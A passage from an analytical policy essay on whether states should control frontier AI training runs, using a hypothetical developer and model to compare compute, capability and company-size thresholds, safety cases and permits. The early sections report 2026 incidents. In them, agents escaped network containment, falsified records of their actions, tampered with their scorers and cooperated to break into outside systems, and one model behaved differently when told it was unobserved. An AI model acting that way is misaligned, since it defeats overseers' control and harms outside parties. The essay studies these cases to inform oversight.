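OpenAI's next reported incident was smaller, but it happened during training. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to find information about a blogger in a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent unauthorised questions to a public chatbot. No outsider seems to have been affected except the chatbot's operator.

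The failures at OpenAI are more worrying. The company had written a safety case for the run, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. In it, the company assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. An alert reached a human reviewer, but the run failed to stop automatically, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

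OpenAI abandoned that model's training. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested its systems further. An official examining a finished model months later would probably have learned of the episode only if OpenAI disclosed it.

### Stolen weights

A thief can take a model's weights as soon as they exist. Harris and colleagues list theft as a risk of training itself, and expect the risk to grow during testing and internal deployment, when more people have access. In 2023 they judged that most leading companies lacked the security to keep out a foreign state, and that anyone who obtained a model could adapt it for use as a weapon for a few hundred dollars. The companies have had reason to improve their security in the three years since.

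For Larkfield, the danger increases as the training run nears its end and the weights become worth stealing. If a foreign intelligence service copies them in June, the thieves could run Tern without any safeguards, even if it fails the September examination and Larkfield keeps it off the market.

This is the clearest case for a legal duty that begins before release. But the duty would be to guard the weights, and Larkfield could fulfil it while training any model it liked. Officials would need a say over training only if no company could guard a particular model well enough, because then the safest course might be not to train it. OpenAI's July incident suggests how hard it can be to guard weights. Its agents reached confidential credentials on a research cluster, and the company afterwards tightened access to its weights and test environments.

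### Abilities that nobody expected

Developers have to test for a model's abilities because they cannot determine them by inspecting its weights, so they find mainly what they look for. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environments that held its agents, but the agents escaped by discovering flaws that nobody had known about.

The agents also did things together that none of them could have done alone. Wijk and colleagues found that some ran experiments that put their own task at risk to gather information for the others. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it thinks they carried the habit into settings where it had not provided one. Agents that reasoned more were also more likely to join the message board, and some agents in the evaluation could reason for far longer than any product OpenAI sells. An examiner who tested one copy of the model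 for an hour could easily have missed all this.

Testing during training as well as at the end would shorten the time in which an ability goes unnoticed, but it would also carry its own risk. Harris and colleagues point out that testing whether a model can copy itself requires giving it an opportunity to do so.

### Passing the test

A model can pass a test and misbehave later simply because the test was unlike the situations it went on to face. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of the behaviour seen in its incidents. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs both that it was simulated and that it was real. It has since added one.

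It would be worse if a model recognised tests and adapted to them, and there were partial signs of this in 2026. OpenAI's agents extensively researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small, successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they checked. OpenAI saw little evidence that the agents were trying to fool human reviewers as well as the automatic scorer. Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight in its own incidents, but Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

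Retraining may make matters worse. If Larkfield retrains Tern every time it fails a safety test, the retraining may remove the bad behaviour or produce a version of Tern that hides it, and the finished model might look the same either way.

Training records can help tell these apart. OpenAI reviewed the transcripts of a training run behind the July model and found that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems had increased as the run went on, and that training had rewarded some of it. An inspector who examined only the finished model would not have seen this. This is a good reason to give inspectors access to training records, whether or not they can also forbid a run.

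### Agents that nobody could test safely

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) goes further, arguing that developers should not build some agents at all, because no test could show that they were safe. The paper focuses on long-term planning agents, which are designed to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a goal best over a long period.

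Suppose a developer trains an AI agent to collect as much reward as it can over many years. Because people could one day withhold the reward, a capable enough agent would have a reason to take away their power to do so. The developer can find out whether the agent would act on that reason only by giving it a chance to. A real chance would make the test dangerous, but if the chance is fake and the agent can tell, its good behaviour shows only that it recognised a test. Cohen and colleagues therefore want governments to forbid building such agents above some level of capability, and to control the resources needed to build them.

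The dilemma does not hold if Tern cannot distinguish a fake chance from a real one, because the fake would then be both safe and informative. The argument therefore depends on agents becoming better at spotting fakes than people are at making them. Current models do not spot fakes consistently, and they can also make the opposite mistake, as Mythos 5 did when it treated the real internet as a simulation.

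But convincing fakes are hard to make. In Anthropic's imitation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake, so Anthropic is unsure how far these results apply to real situations. It learned a great deal about Mythos 5 from the run that reached the real internet by mistake, but that run harmed a security firm.

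The premise about motives has weaker support. OpenAI's agents did try to tamper with the process that scored them, a small version of what Cohen and colleagues predict. But they were pursuing a test score and had no apparent plan to keep people from ever switching them off. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task. OpenAI's investigators could also follow much of what happened because the agents wrote openly about their cheating in their reasoning. Testing agents like these still yields information, even if it is sometimes unsafe.

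So the argument may justify a ban on a kind of agent that does not yet exist. Officials would have to apply the ban before anyone built such an agent, so they would need to predict its abilities from its training method and computing power.

### Whether better containment would be enough

Critics of training controls can accept everything that happened in 2026 and still oppose the controls. In their view, the companies failed to contain dangerous experiments. If a virus escapes from a laboratory, they argue, the laboratory needs better seals and inspections, but the leak is no reason for the state to choose which viruses it may study.

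Much of the evidence supports them. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but had not switched it on for the July evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though it improved the software with hindsight. It also found that the instructions and software surrounding its commercial products could make attacks on outside infrastructure over 100 times less likely. A permit office would probably not have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI could have shown officials an environment it had tested and believed secure.

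But containment kept failing after repairs. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day the company finished rebuilding the service they had broken. The September escape followed weeks of further security work. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Monitoring can also fail. Anthropic tested newly built monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript and found that they would have missed the attack, because they too accepted the model's insistence that everything was simulated.

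What a company rewards in training also affects whether a model does harm. Anthropic built a simplified copy of the Hugging Face scenario and ran nine models through it. The eight ordinary models never attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs. The simulation was crude, but the difference is hard to blame on containment, since every model faced the same barriers. This suggests that a rule covering only security would miss part of the cause.

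Correcting the rewards does not fully solve the problem either. In September, OpenAI's training was already penalising the behaviour, and the agent did it anyway.

The critics are right that these incidents do not show a need for training permits. But they are wrong to treat security rules as an alternative to control over training, because a security rule that binds a company during a training run is a form of such control. The state could require companies to monitor every run, test whether training rewards cheating, and report escapes, without deciding which models anyone may train. It could also set a time limit for stopping a run. OpenAI now has a similar limit of its own, which it is free to change. For the most severe alerts, it expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

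## Which models and companies a rule should cover

A rule requiring that training runs be monitored and escapes reported has to specify which runs it covers. Students and small firms train AI models every day, and an office that had to watch every run would have little time for the few that matter. Legislators can draw the line by the size of the training run, by what the model can do, or by the size of the company.

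| Basis of the line | What officials measure | When they can know it | How a developer could escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train the model | Roughly before training, precisely afterwards | Get more ability from fewer operations, or hide part of the run |
| Capability | Results on tests | Only once there is a model to test | Avoid testing, or tune the model to the test |
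| Company size | Revenue or research spending | At any time, from accounts and budgets | Split the company, or copy the leaders cheaply |

The third column matters most for control over training. If Larkfield doesn't have to guard Tern's weights until Tern fails a test in September, the duty will come too late to stop a theft in June.

### Counting operations

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute before a run starts:

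*C ≈ 6ND*

*N* is the number of weights, also called parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, a weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when the algorithm works out how to correct it. Suppose Larkfield plans to train Tern with 500 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

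*C ≈ 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP*

The word "active" is needed because many large models send each token through only part of the network. If Tern stored 2 trillion parameters and used a quarter of them for each token, putting all 2 trillion into the formula would give 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, four times as many as the chips performed.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. US state laws set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶. Tern's training took 6 × 10²⁵, so the presumption would apply to it in Europe, but it would not count as a frontier model under the state laws.

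Officials can check Larkfield's figure against its hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. Training Tern in twelve weeks would therefore take about 26,500 A100s, and more in practice, because chips rarely run at full speed. A cloud provider could confirm that Larkfield had rented roughly that much computing power without seeing its data or code.

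Much of the case for using compute as a first filter is that officials can detect and count it, as Sastry and colleagues emphasise, and that it is hard to cheat on, as Heim and Koessler add. A developer can tune a model to do well or badly on a particular benchmark, but if it uses less compute with the same methods, it gets a weaker model. Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler put the hardware cost of a training run of 10²⁶ operations at about $70 million in 2024, on optimistic assumptions about rental prices, so a threshold at that level would exempt universities and most start-ups.

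Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would prefer to regulate dangerous abilities directly, but points out that developers often discover these abilities only after training, or even after release.

People in this debate generally agree that compute measures danger only indirectly. Heim and Koessler describe three imperfect correlations between the two. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater ability, and greater ability tends to mean greater risk. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and want regulators to use it only to choose which models to examine.

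### How a fixed number ages

Suppose better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. About twenty months after Tern, the compute needed for an equally able model would fall below the European line. After two years, a rival could build one with 6 × 10²⁵ ÷ 9, or about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both the European and American lines. The rival need not be trying to avoid regulation. Heim and Koessler also distinguish ordinary technical progress from deliberate circumvention, but an equally dangerous model escapes scrutiny either way.

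A fixed compute threshold covers more models over time, because the largest developers keep making their training runs larger and chips keep getting cheaper. When Hooker wrote in July 2024, no released model had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above that level by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10²⁵.

These trends would require opposite corrections to the threshold. It should fall as algorithms improve if the rule is meant to catch every model that could help someone build a weapon, but rise as the frontier advances if the rule is meant to watch only the handful of models there. Much of the disagreement about where to set the threshold is about which purpose the law should serve.

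Some laws allow their thresholds to be revised. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the European Commission can change the EU AI Act's thresholds itself to reflect more efficient algorithms and hardware, while California requires only a yearly reassessment. The Act also defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model that crosses the threshold is only presumed to meet a standard that changes as those models improve.

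In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released that year, using an index that combines compute with several other measures. The threshold would keep up with the field but be less predictable. Larkfield could not be sure in the spring whether Tern would be covered, because that would depend on what everyone else released by December.

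### What training compute leaves out

Hooker's deeper objection is that no government has explained why the line should be at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's average error falls as compute grows, but they are much worse at predicting when a particular skill will appear, which is what a regulator needs to know. For example, the Biden order set a separate line of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. At least one model soon exceeded it sixfold, and Hooker saw no clear sign that such models were more dangerous than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid that line by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

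Hooker also lists small models that beat much larger ones. For example, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beats Falcon 180B. This shows that size is a bad measure of ability, but it is weaker evidence against compute thresholds, which count parameters multiplied by training tokens, because a small model may have trained on far more text.

Her point about work done after pre-training has become more important since she wrote. Letting a model reason for longer before it answers, for example, uses inference compute, the computation used to run a model. Heim and Koessler accept that enhancements after pre-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold, could then perform like one trained with 4 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁶. They reply that evaluators should test the model with its enhancements,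 not without them. That is sensible, but it helps only with models already above the threshold.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers counting inference compute toward the threshold and finds serious problems with it, because a model's coverage would then depend on how people used it. The benefits of extra inference compute are limited, though, and a model of GPT-4's ability probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal computing time.

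GPT-5 is the best-known example of the problem. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, though it did better on many useful tasks. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods of teaching models to reason then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could cut pre-training to $20 million, leave post-training at $2 million, and get the same performance.

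Epoch AI also notes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release used less than three times its training compute. Belfield puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, so most of those models were probably below 6 × 10²⁵, the figure for Tern. The 10²⁶ threshold in US state law would have missed them, though the European threshold could have covered them. These are outside estimates, since companies rarely publish the numbers, but they suggest that the US threshold did not reliably identify frontier models before late 2025. Epoch AI expected the older trend to return, with GPT-6 using more compute than GPT-4.5. If it does, the US threshold will work better, at least for the newest models.

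The change in methods also makes compute harder to count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1%. By 2025, industry observers put post-training at 10% to 20% of the total, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). If Larkfield had used 9 × 10²⁵ operations to pre-train Tern and another 1.5 × 10²⁵ on post-training, Tern would cross the 10²⁶ threshold only under a law that counted both.

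Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether the total should include the compute that another model used to write training data, or the part of a run that crashed and had to start again, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. The European Act's explanatory text includes synthetic data and fine-tuning in the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that different states will answer these questions differently, and that companies will count their compute in ways that keep them just under the threshold.

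A developer could also stay under the compute threshold by distilling a large model into a smaller one. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Fenwick doubts that this would reliably work in Europe, because the EU AI Act also allows officials to classify a model by benchmarks and other indicators. Officials would not have that option under a law that used compute alone.

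Spreading a training run over many sites does not reduce the number of operations, so it would not lawfully exempt Larkfield from the rule, but it may hide the operations from officials. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that officials may struggle to detect a run divided between disconnected clusters or stretched over time unless they can link the records. This problem calls for better auditing, whereas efficient algorithms and longer reasoning weaken the threshold even when every company reports honestly.

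### Measuring what the model can do

If the worry is that a model can break into computers, an obvious solution is to test whether it can. A capability threshold imposes a duty once a model reaches a certain score on a test or performs a certain task. It would cover a small, efficient model that a compute threshold missed, but not a huge one that was only good at translation.

But a developer needs a working model before it can test the model's abilities, and even then the results may not be stable. Ball and Ramakrishnan think these abilities are hardest to establish during training, when they are still changing. There is also little agreement on which results should cause alarm. Some experiments suggest that models might deceive their developers to protect their existing goals, but researchers dispute how well these experiments predict behaviour outside the laboratory.

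A capability threshold can also discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities. If a developer comes under expensive rules only when it finds such an ability, it can save money by running few tests and making them easy. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard this incentive as especially harmful because the public still depends on developers for much of what it knows about their models. The incentive would be weaker if officials or outside evaluators did the testing, but the law would then need another way to decide whose models they test.

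The American federal government already has a capability threshold, but the public cannot see it. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose hacking abilities pass a threshold set through a classified benchmarking process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The designation is used in a voluntary review before release, and the order expressly rules out using its section on these models to create a licence.

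So a "covered frontier model" need not be among the most capable models overall. A model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking would seem to fall outside the definition, since the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order leaves the definition to officials and that narrow criteria could leave gaps.

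It is unclear to outsiders how broad the criteria are. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* relays a Politico report that the secret testing framework would cover only American developers' top products. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the agency wants much broader access, though its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. Both reports may be true, since the NSA could want more access than a voluntary framework gives it.

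Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, acknowledges that publishing the benchmark could help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. But she objects that secrecy prevents researchers and smaller companies from knowing what the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. The order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", but some of the people who build a model may lack the clearance to see its result.

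This is tolerable in a voluntary scheme, where a company that guesses wrongly breaks no law, but it would be much harder to defend if the designation carried penalties. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) suggests a compromise borrowed from export controls. For decades, these have combined public technical limits, such as the length of an encryption key, with secret government methods of assessment. For AI, the government would publish a compute or capability screen so developers know when to expect a review, and keep the hacking tests classified. A developer that tuned its model to the public screen would still face a test it had not seen.

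### Covering companies instead of models

The simplest thing to measure about Larkfield is its revenue. California, New York and Illinois all use annual revenue of more than $500 million to identify the large developers that must meet their main safety and reporting duties. The Paypers reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are among those that have to register in New York by 1 January 2027. Under California's law, a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer, and one that also has revenue above $500 million is a large frontier developer with more duties. Tern is below the compute threshold at 6 × 10²⁵ operations, so Larkfield would stay outside the law however much it earned.

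Revenue is easy to verify, and a revenue test protects small firms, but it starts to cover a company late. Larkfield may have billions from investors and almost no customers in the spring, when it is training Tern. A revenue test would treat Larkfield as a small business during the months when Tern's weights become worth stealing.

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a threshold based on what a company spends. Their sample statute would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. Like compute, spending can be measured before a model is finished, and a budget is available at any time. A spending threshold also avoids part of the GPT-5 problem. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run but more for its development overall, including experiments, because OpenAI's research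 computing budget grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The company was plainly at the frontier in both years, even though its newest model looked smaller when measured by training compute.

Their main argument, however, is that much of the danger comes from how a company behaves rather than from any one model. A developer might let a foreign state steal a new training method, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its monitoring, or quietly abolish its safety committee. Models can also be dangerous in combination. For example, one may be a skilled agent with no knowledge of biological weapons, while another has the knowledge but cannot act on it. The Hugging Face break-in fits this argument well, because hundreds of agents cooperated in it and OpenAI had missed or misread the warnings. A rule based only on how much compute went into the model would not have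 addressed most of what went wrong.

Regulating the company also avoids deciding what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their products, so requiring a report for every new model leads to arguments about whether an update is big enough to count as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have large developers report at regular intervals on any major new abilities they have found, and between those reports whenever they make a decision likely to add serious risk. They compare this with banking, where one failure in a firm's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. It makes more sense to regulate each drug individually because a medicine usually stays the same after it leaves the factory.

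Larkfield might try to split into two firms that each spend $600 million. Courts and regulators have dealt with similar attempts in banking, labour law and other fields by treating companies under common control as one. The split would also be easy to notice because there are so few frontier developers.

Definitions are more of a problem than Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge. Their sample text counts research aimed at reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", a phrase lawyers could easily dispute. A large technology company would also have to decide which of its engineers and chips worked on covered research. But the leading developers spend so much more than $1 billion that most of these disputes would not affect whether the law covered them.

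A spending test is harder to apply to companies that copy the leaders cheaply. The leaders' spending includes years of failed experiments, which a firm can skip by copying the method that worked. It could match last year's best models for far less than $1 billion. If those models were good enough to help someone make a biological weapon, the test would miss a dangerous developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer. They think strict limits on possessing such models would threaten personal liberty, and they put more hope in strengthening hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure against attack. They claim only that the leading companies would still need rules of their own, which seems right.

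### Matching the measure to the power

How much these weaknesses matter depends on what happens to a company that crosses the threshold. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute and cost thresholds for duties such as registration, because covering too many companies mainly creates some unnecessary paperwork. Mistakes are more serious when crossing the threshold triggers a ban on release, because the public loses everything a wrongly banned, harmless model could have done.

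Heim and Koessler conclude that the cruder the measure, the lighter and more reversible the duty should be. In the spring, Larkfield's planned compute or research spending could justify requiring a notification and better security. By September officials can test Tern itself, and the decision about its release should depend mainly on the results. Ball and Ramakrishnan also allow for a mixed approach, in which a law would cover every company that has trained at least one model above 10²⁶ operations and then regulate the company's conduct as a whole. They call this a sensible intermediate step, though it would keep some of the faults of counting compute.

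A licence for training fits this rule badly, because it gives officials their strongest power when they have only crude measures to go on. Supporters can reply that compute would decide only who has to apply. Belfield, for example, imagines that developers might first submit a safety case for a large run, and regulators might later approve or refuse the run after examining the risks. That is fairer than refusing a run because of its size. Still, developers would have to predict the abilities of a model that does not yet exist, and Hooker's evidence suggests that nobody can do this very well.

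## State control of training runs

In the spring, before Larkfield starts training Tern, a regulator can look at a budget, a design and some smaller models, but Tern does not exist yet. That matters a great deal if officials can forbid the run, but hardly at all if they only want to know that it is coming.

| Instrument | What Larkfield hands over | Who decides, and by what test | What follows a "no" |
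|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Date, size and place of the run | Nobody; officials only check the report | The run goes ahead; silence brings a fine |
| Security standard for weights | Its security plan, and access for hired attackers | An inspector, by whether the attackers get in | Larkfield closes the gap before it trains |
| Customer checks | Its identity, its owners and the size of its order | The compute provider, under state rules | No chips from that provider |
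| Safety case | A written argument with evidence | A reviewer, by whether the argument holds | Larkfield changes the run or its precautions |
| Training permit | All of the above, plus forecasts of Tern's abilities | A public authority, by whether the risk is acceptable | No run |
| Power to halt | Alerts, records and saved copies of Tern | An official, by signs of danger in the run | The run stops, perhaps for good |
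| Ban above a set level | Evidence that Tern will stay below the level | An agency or court, by a limit in the statute | No run, and prosecution for trying |

As of December 2026, neither US federal law nor the EU AI Act requires a permit to train a model.

### Notice of a run

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to notify the government of large training runs and to report how they protected the training process and who held the model weights. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover runs planned for the next six months. These reporting requirements did not let officials refuse a run, and they lost their basis when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

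The European duty is still in force. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that its model will cross it. According to the AI Act's preamble, developers can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold, because they book computing power well ahead. Larkfield may argue that Tern is harmless despite its size, and the Commission may disagree, but the dispute would be about Larkfield's duties, not about whether it may train Tern.

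Those duties include testing the model, securing it, reporting serious incidents and assessing risks from its development as well as its sale and use. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so it is less clear which duties Larkfield would have for a model it never meant to sell. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI told the Commission's AI Office about its July break-in, but questions how far the Act's reporting duty extends.

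Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants developers to report more than the size of a run. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposes five principles for federal legislation. The conservative blog Hot Air, which dislikes the plan, summarises it in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). According to that summary, the first principle would have companies assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, and again before using or releasing it. They would disclose serious incidents publicly and share sensitive material with evaluators or regulators without having to publish it.

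The blogger thezvi likes the idea but asks who would decide what an assessment must contain and whether it is good enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept its own policy alongside it. Officials can check a date, a location and a number of chips against outside records, but they have much less to check a risk assessment against unless they can also see the tests behind it.

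### Guarding the weights

A security standard is the easiest strong rule to apply before training because the cluster it covers already exists. Officials only need to know whether someone could get into the cluster and steal Tern, not what Tern will be able to do.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that frontier developers secure their whole development environment against outsiders and their own staff. Developers would publish a general description of their security, give a designated agency the details on request, and test their defences regularly. Amodei's November plan would also have outside teams try to break through the protection around weights and secret training methods.

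Anthropic's own conduct gives some idea of how much time and staff a demanding standard might require. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no security incident prompted the decision. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters and has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. It has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are to follow.

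Some people doubted the explanation. One critic quoted by Hot Air suggested that Anthropic had missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this is true, which is a reason to want an inspector. If an inspector had found the security inadequate in November and told Anthropic to wait, the delay would have been the same length, but nobody would have had to guess the motive.

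A standard of this kind can stop a training run, so in practice it works like a permit, except that Larkfield knows what it has to fix.

### Checks by compute providers

Governments could require companies that rent out AI chips to verify who their customers are, as banks must. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department proposed such rules in January 2024, including identity checks on foreign customers.

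In Larkfield's case, the provider would check who owns the company and see that it wants about 26,500 older chips for twelve weeks. If the provider found that the owners were hiding behind a shell company, it would refuse the order and tell the government.

But the order alone doesn't show whether the customer is training a model or running a chatbot, and Larkfield could split it among three providers. A developer with its own data centres doesn't order from a provider at all. These checks are therefore more useful for finding developers unknown to officials than against the well-known companies that train most frontier models.

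They would also help enforce export policy. Amodei wants to stop people in China from using American data centres remotely, according to the Greek technology publication Infocom, and providers could not block those users without knowing who their customers were.

### A safety case before training

OpenAI already prepares an internal written safety case before any frontier reinforcement-learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. On 14 September 2026, Sam Altman wrote that the industry's older safety frameworks had concentrated on deploying finished models and that attention now had to shift to development. He hoped other companies would develop the use of safety cases further. He welcomed federal safety requirements but said companies should not wait for them.

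For Tern, the central claim might be that the run will not harm anybody outside Larkfield. Three further claims would support it:

1. The cluster has no route to the internet.
2. If Tern finds one anyway, a monitor will notice.
3. Staff will then stop the run within minutes.

Larkfield can test all three barriers before training. It can pay hackers to look for an escape route, plant a fake escape for the monitor to find, and hold a drill. If each barrier fails independently one time in ten, all three fail one time in a thousand.

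The argument depends heavily on that last condition. A tired team may have misconfigured the network and the monitor on the same afternoon. A capable agent, unlike a random fault, may also keep searching until it finds the gap. An agent did this in the run of 20 September, six days after Altman's post. OpenAI had written a safety case for that run.

An outside reviewer might have spotted the weak points in that case or might have missed them too, but would have had the advantage of not having a product that depended on the run finishing. If the reviewer rejected the case, Larkfield could seal the network better and apply again, and nobody would have to predict Tern's abilities.

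A safety case can also rest on inability, the claim that Tern will be too weak to do serious harm whatever happens. This is the usual argument for small models, and it saves a lot of work. It is much harder to make in advance for a frontier model, because the point of the run is to produce abilities that earlier models lacked.

### Permits and vetoes

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) considered requiring licences to develop frontier models as well as to deploy them. They would reserve licensing for the most dangerous activities, where weaker rules would not be enough, and thought it could be excessive for the models of the time.

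Anthropic began to support government power over training only recently. Its June 2026 policy would have let government block the deployment of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The draft bill it circulated in October was narrower in one respect. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Politico's report that officials could have blocked a release or use only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, and large enough to cause over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion.

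Amodei's November plan would extend the power to internal training, under a defined administrative procedure, even if the danger was not imminent. A qualified agency, such as CAISSI, would set capability thresholds and attach safety and security requirements to each. It could block the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its capabilities. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute.

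Suppose one threshold is the ability to break into a well-defended company without human help, and the required safeguards are an isolated cluster and a monitor that has passed an outside test. If Tern seems likely to cross the threshold and Larkfield has neither safeguard, the agency blocks the run. Larkfield can continue the run once it has both. The plan would let models become more capable as long as developers had the safeguards required at each threshold.

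Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. In Common Dreams, he points out that the October draft is the only federal bill the company has supported, and that it contained little of what Amodei now recommends. He would like somebody to write the stronger bill and ask Anthropic whether it supports it. This is a fair test of the company, though it has less to do with whether the plan is good.

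As described, the plan looks more like a veto than a permit, because Larkfield can train unless the agency objects, whereas a permit rule would make it wait for approval. If the agency were understaffed, a permit rule would produce long queues, while a veto would let runs go ahead unexamined. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar point about a proposed pre-release test, which would let developers go ahead if the evaluators missed a deadline. Such a rule would constrain developers only to the extent that the agency had the staff and tools to keep up.

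### Evidence about a model that does not exist

Whichever way the default runs, someone eventually has to say yes or no. The best evidence available in the spring comes from smaller models.

Developers routinely train small versions of a planned model and extrapolate. The average error, known as the loss, usually falls along a smooth curve as compute grows:

*L(C) = E + aC⁻ᵇ*

*C* is the training compute, *E* is the error that no amount of compute would remove, and *a* and *b* are numbers that the developer estimates from its small runs. Suppose *E* is 1.70 and Larkfield gets these results:

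| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Loss above *E* |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²² | 2.100 | 0.400 |
| 6 × 10²³ | 2.020 | 0.320 |
| 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.956 | 0.256 |
| 6 × 10²⁵ (Tern, forecast) | 1.905 | 0.205 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the remaining error, so Larkfield can forecast Tern's loss with some confidence. Such forecasts have worked in practice. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report describes predicting the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

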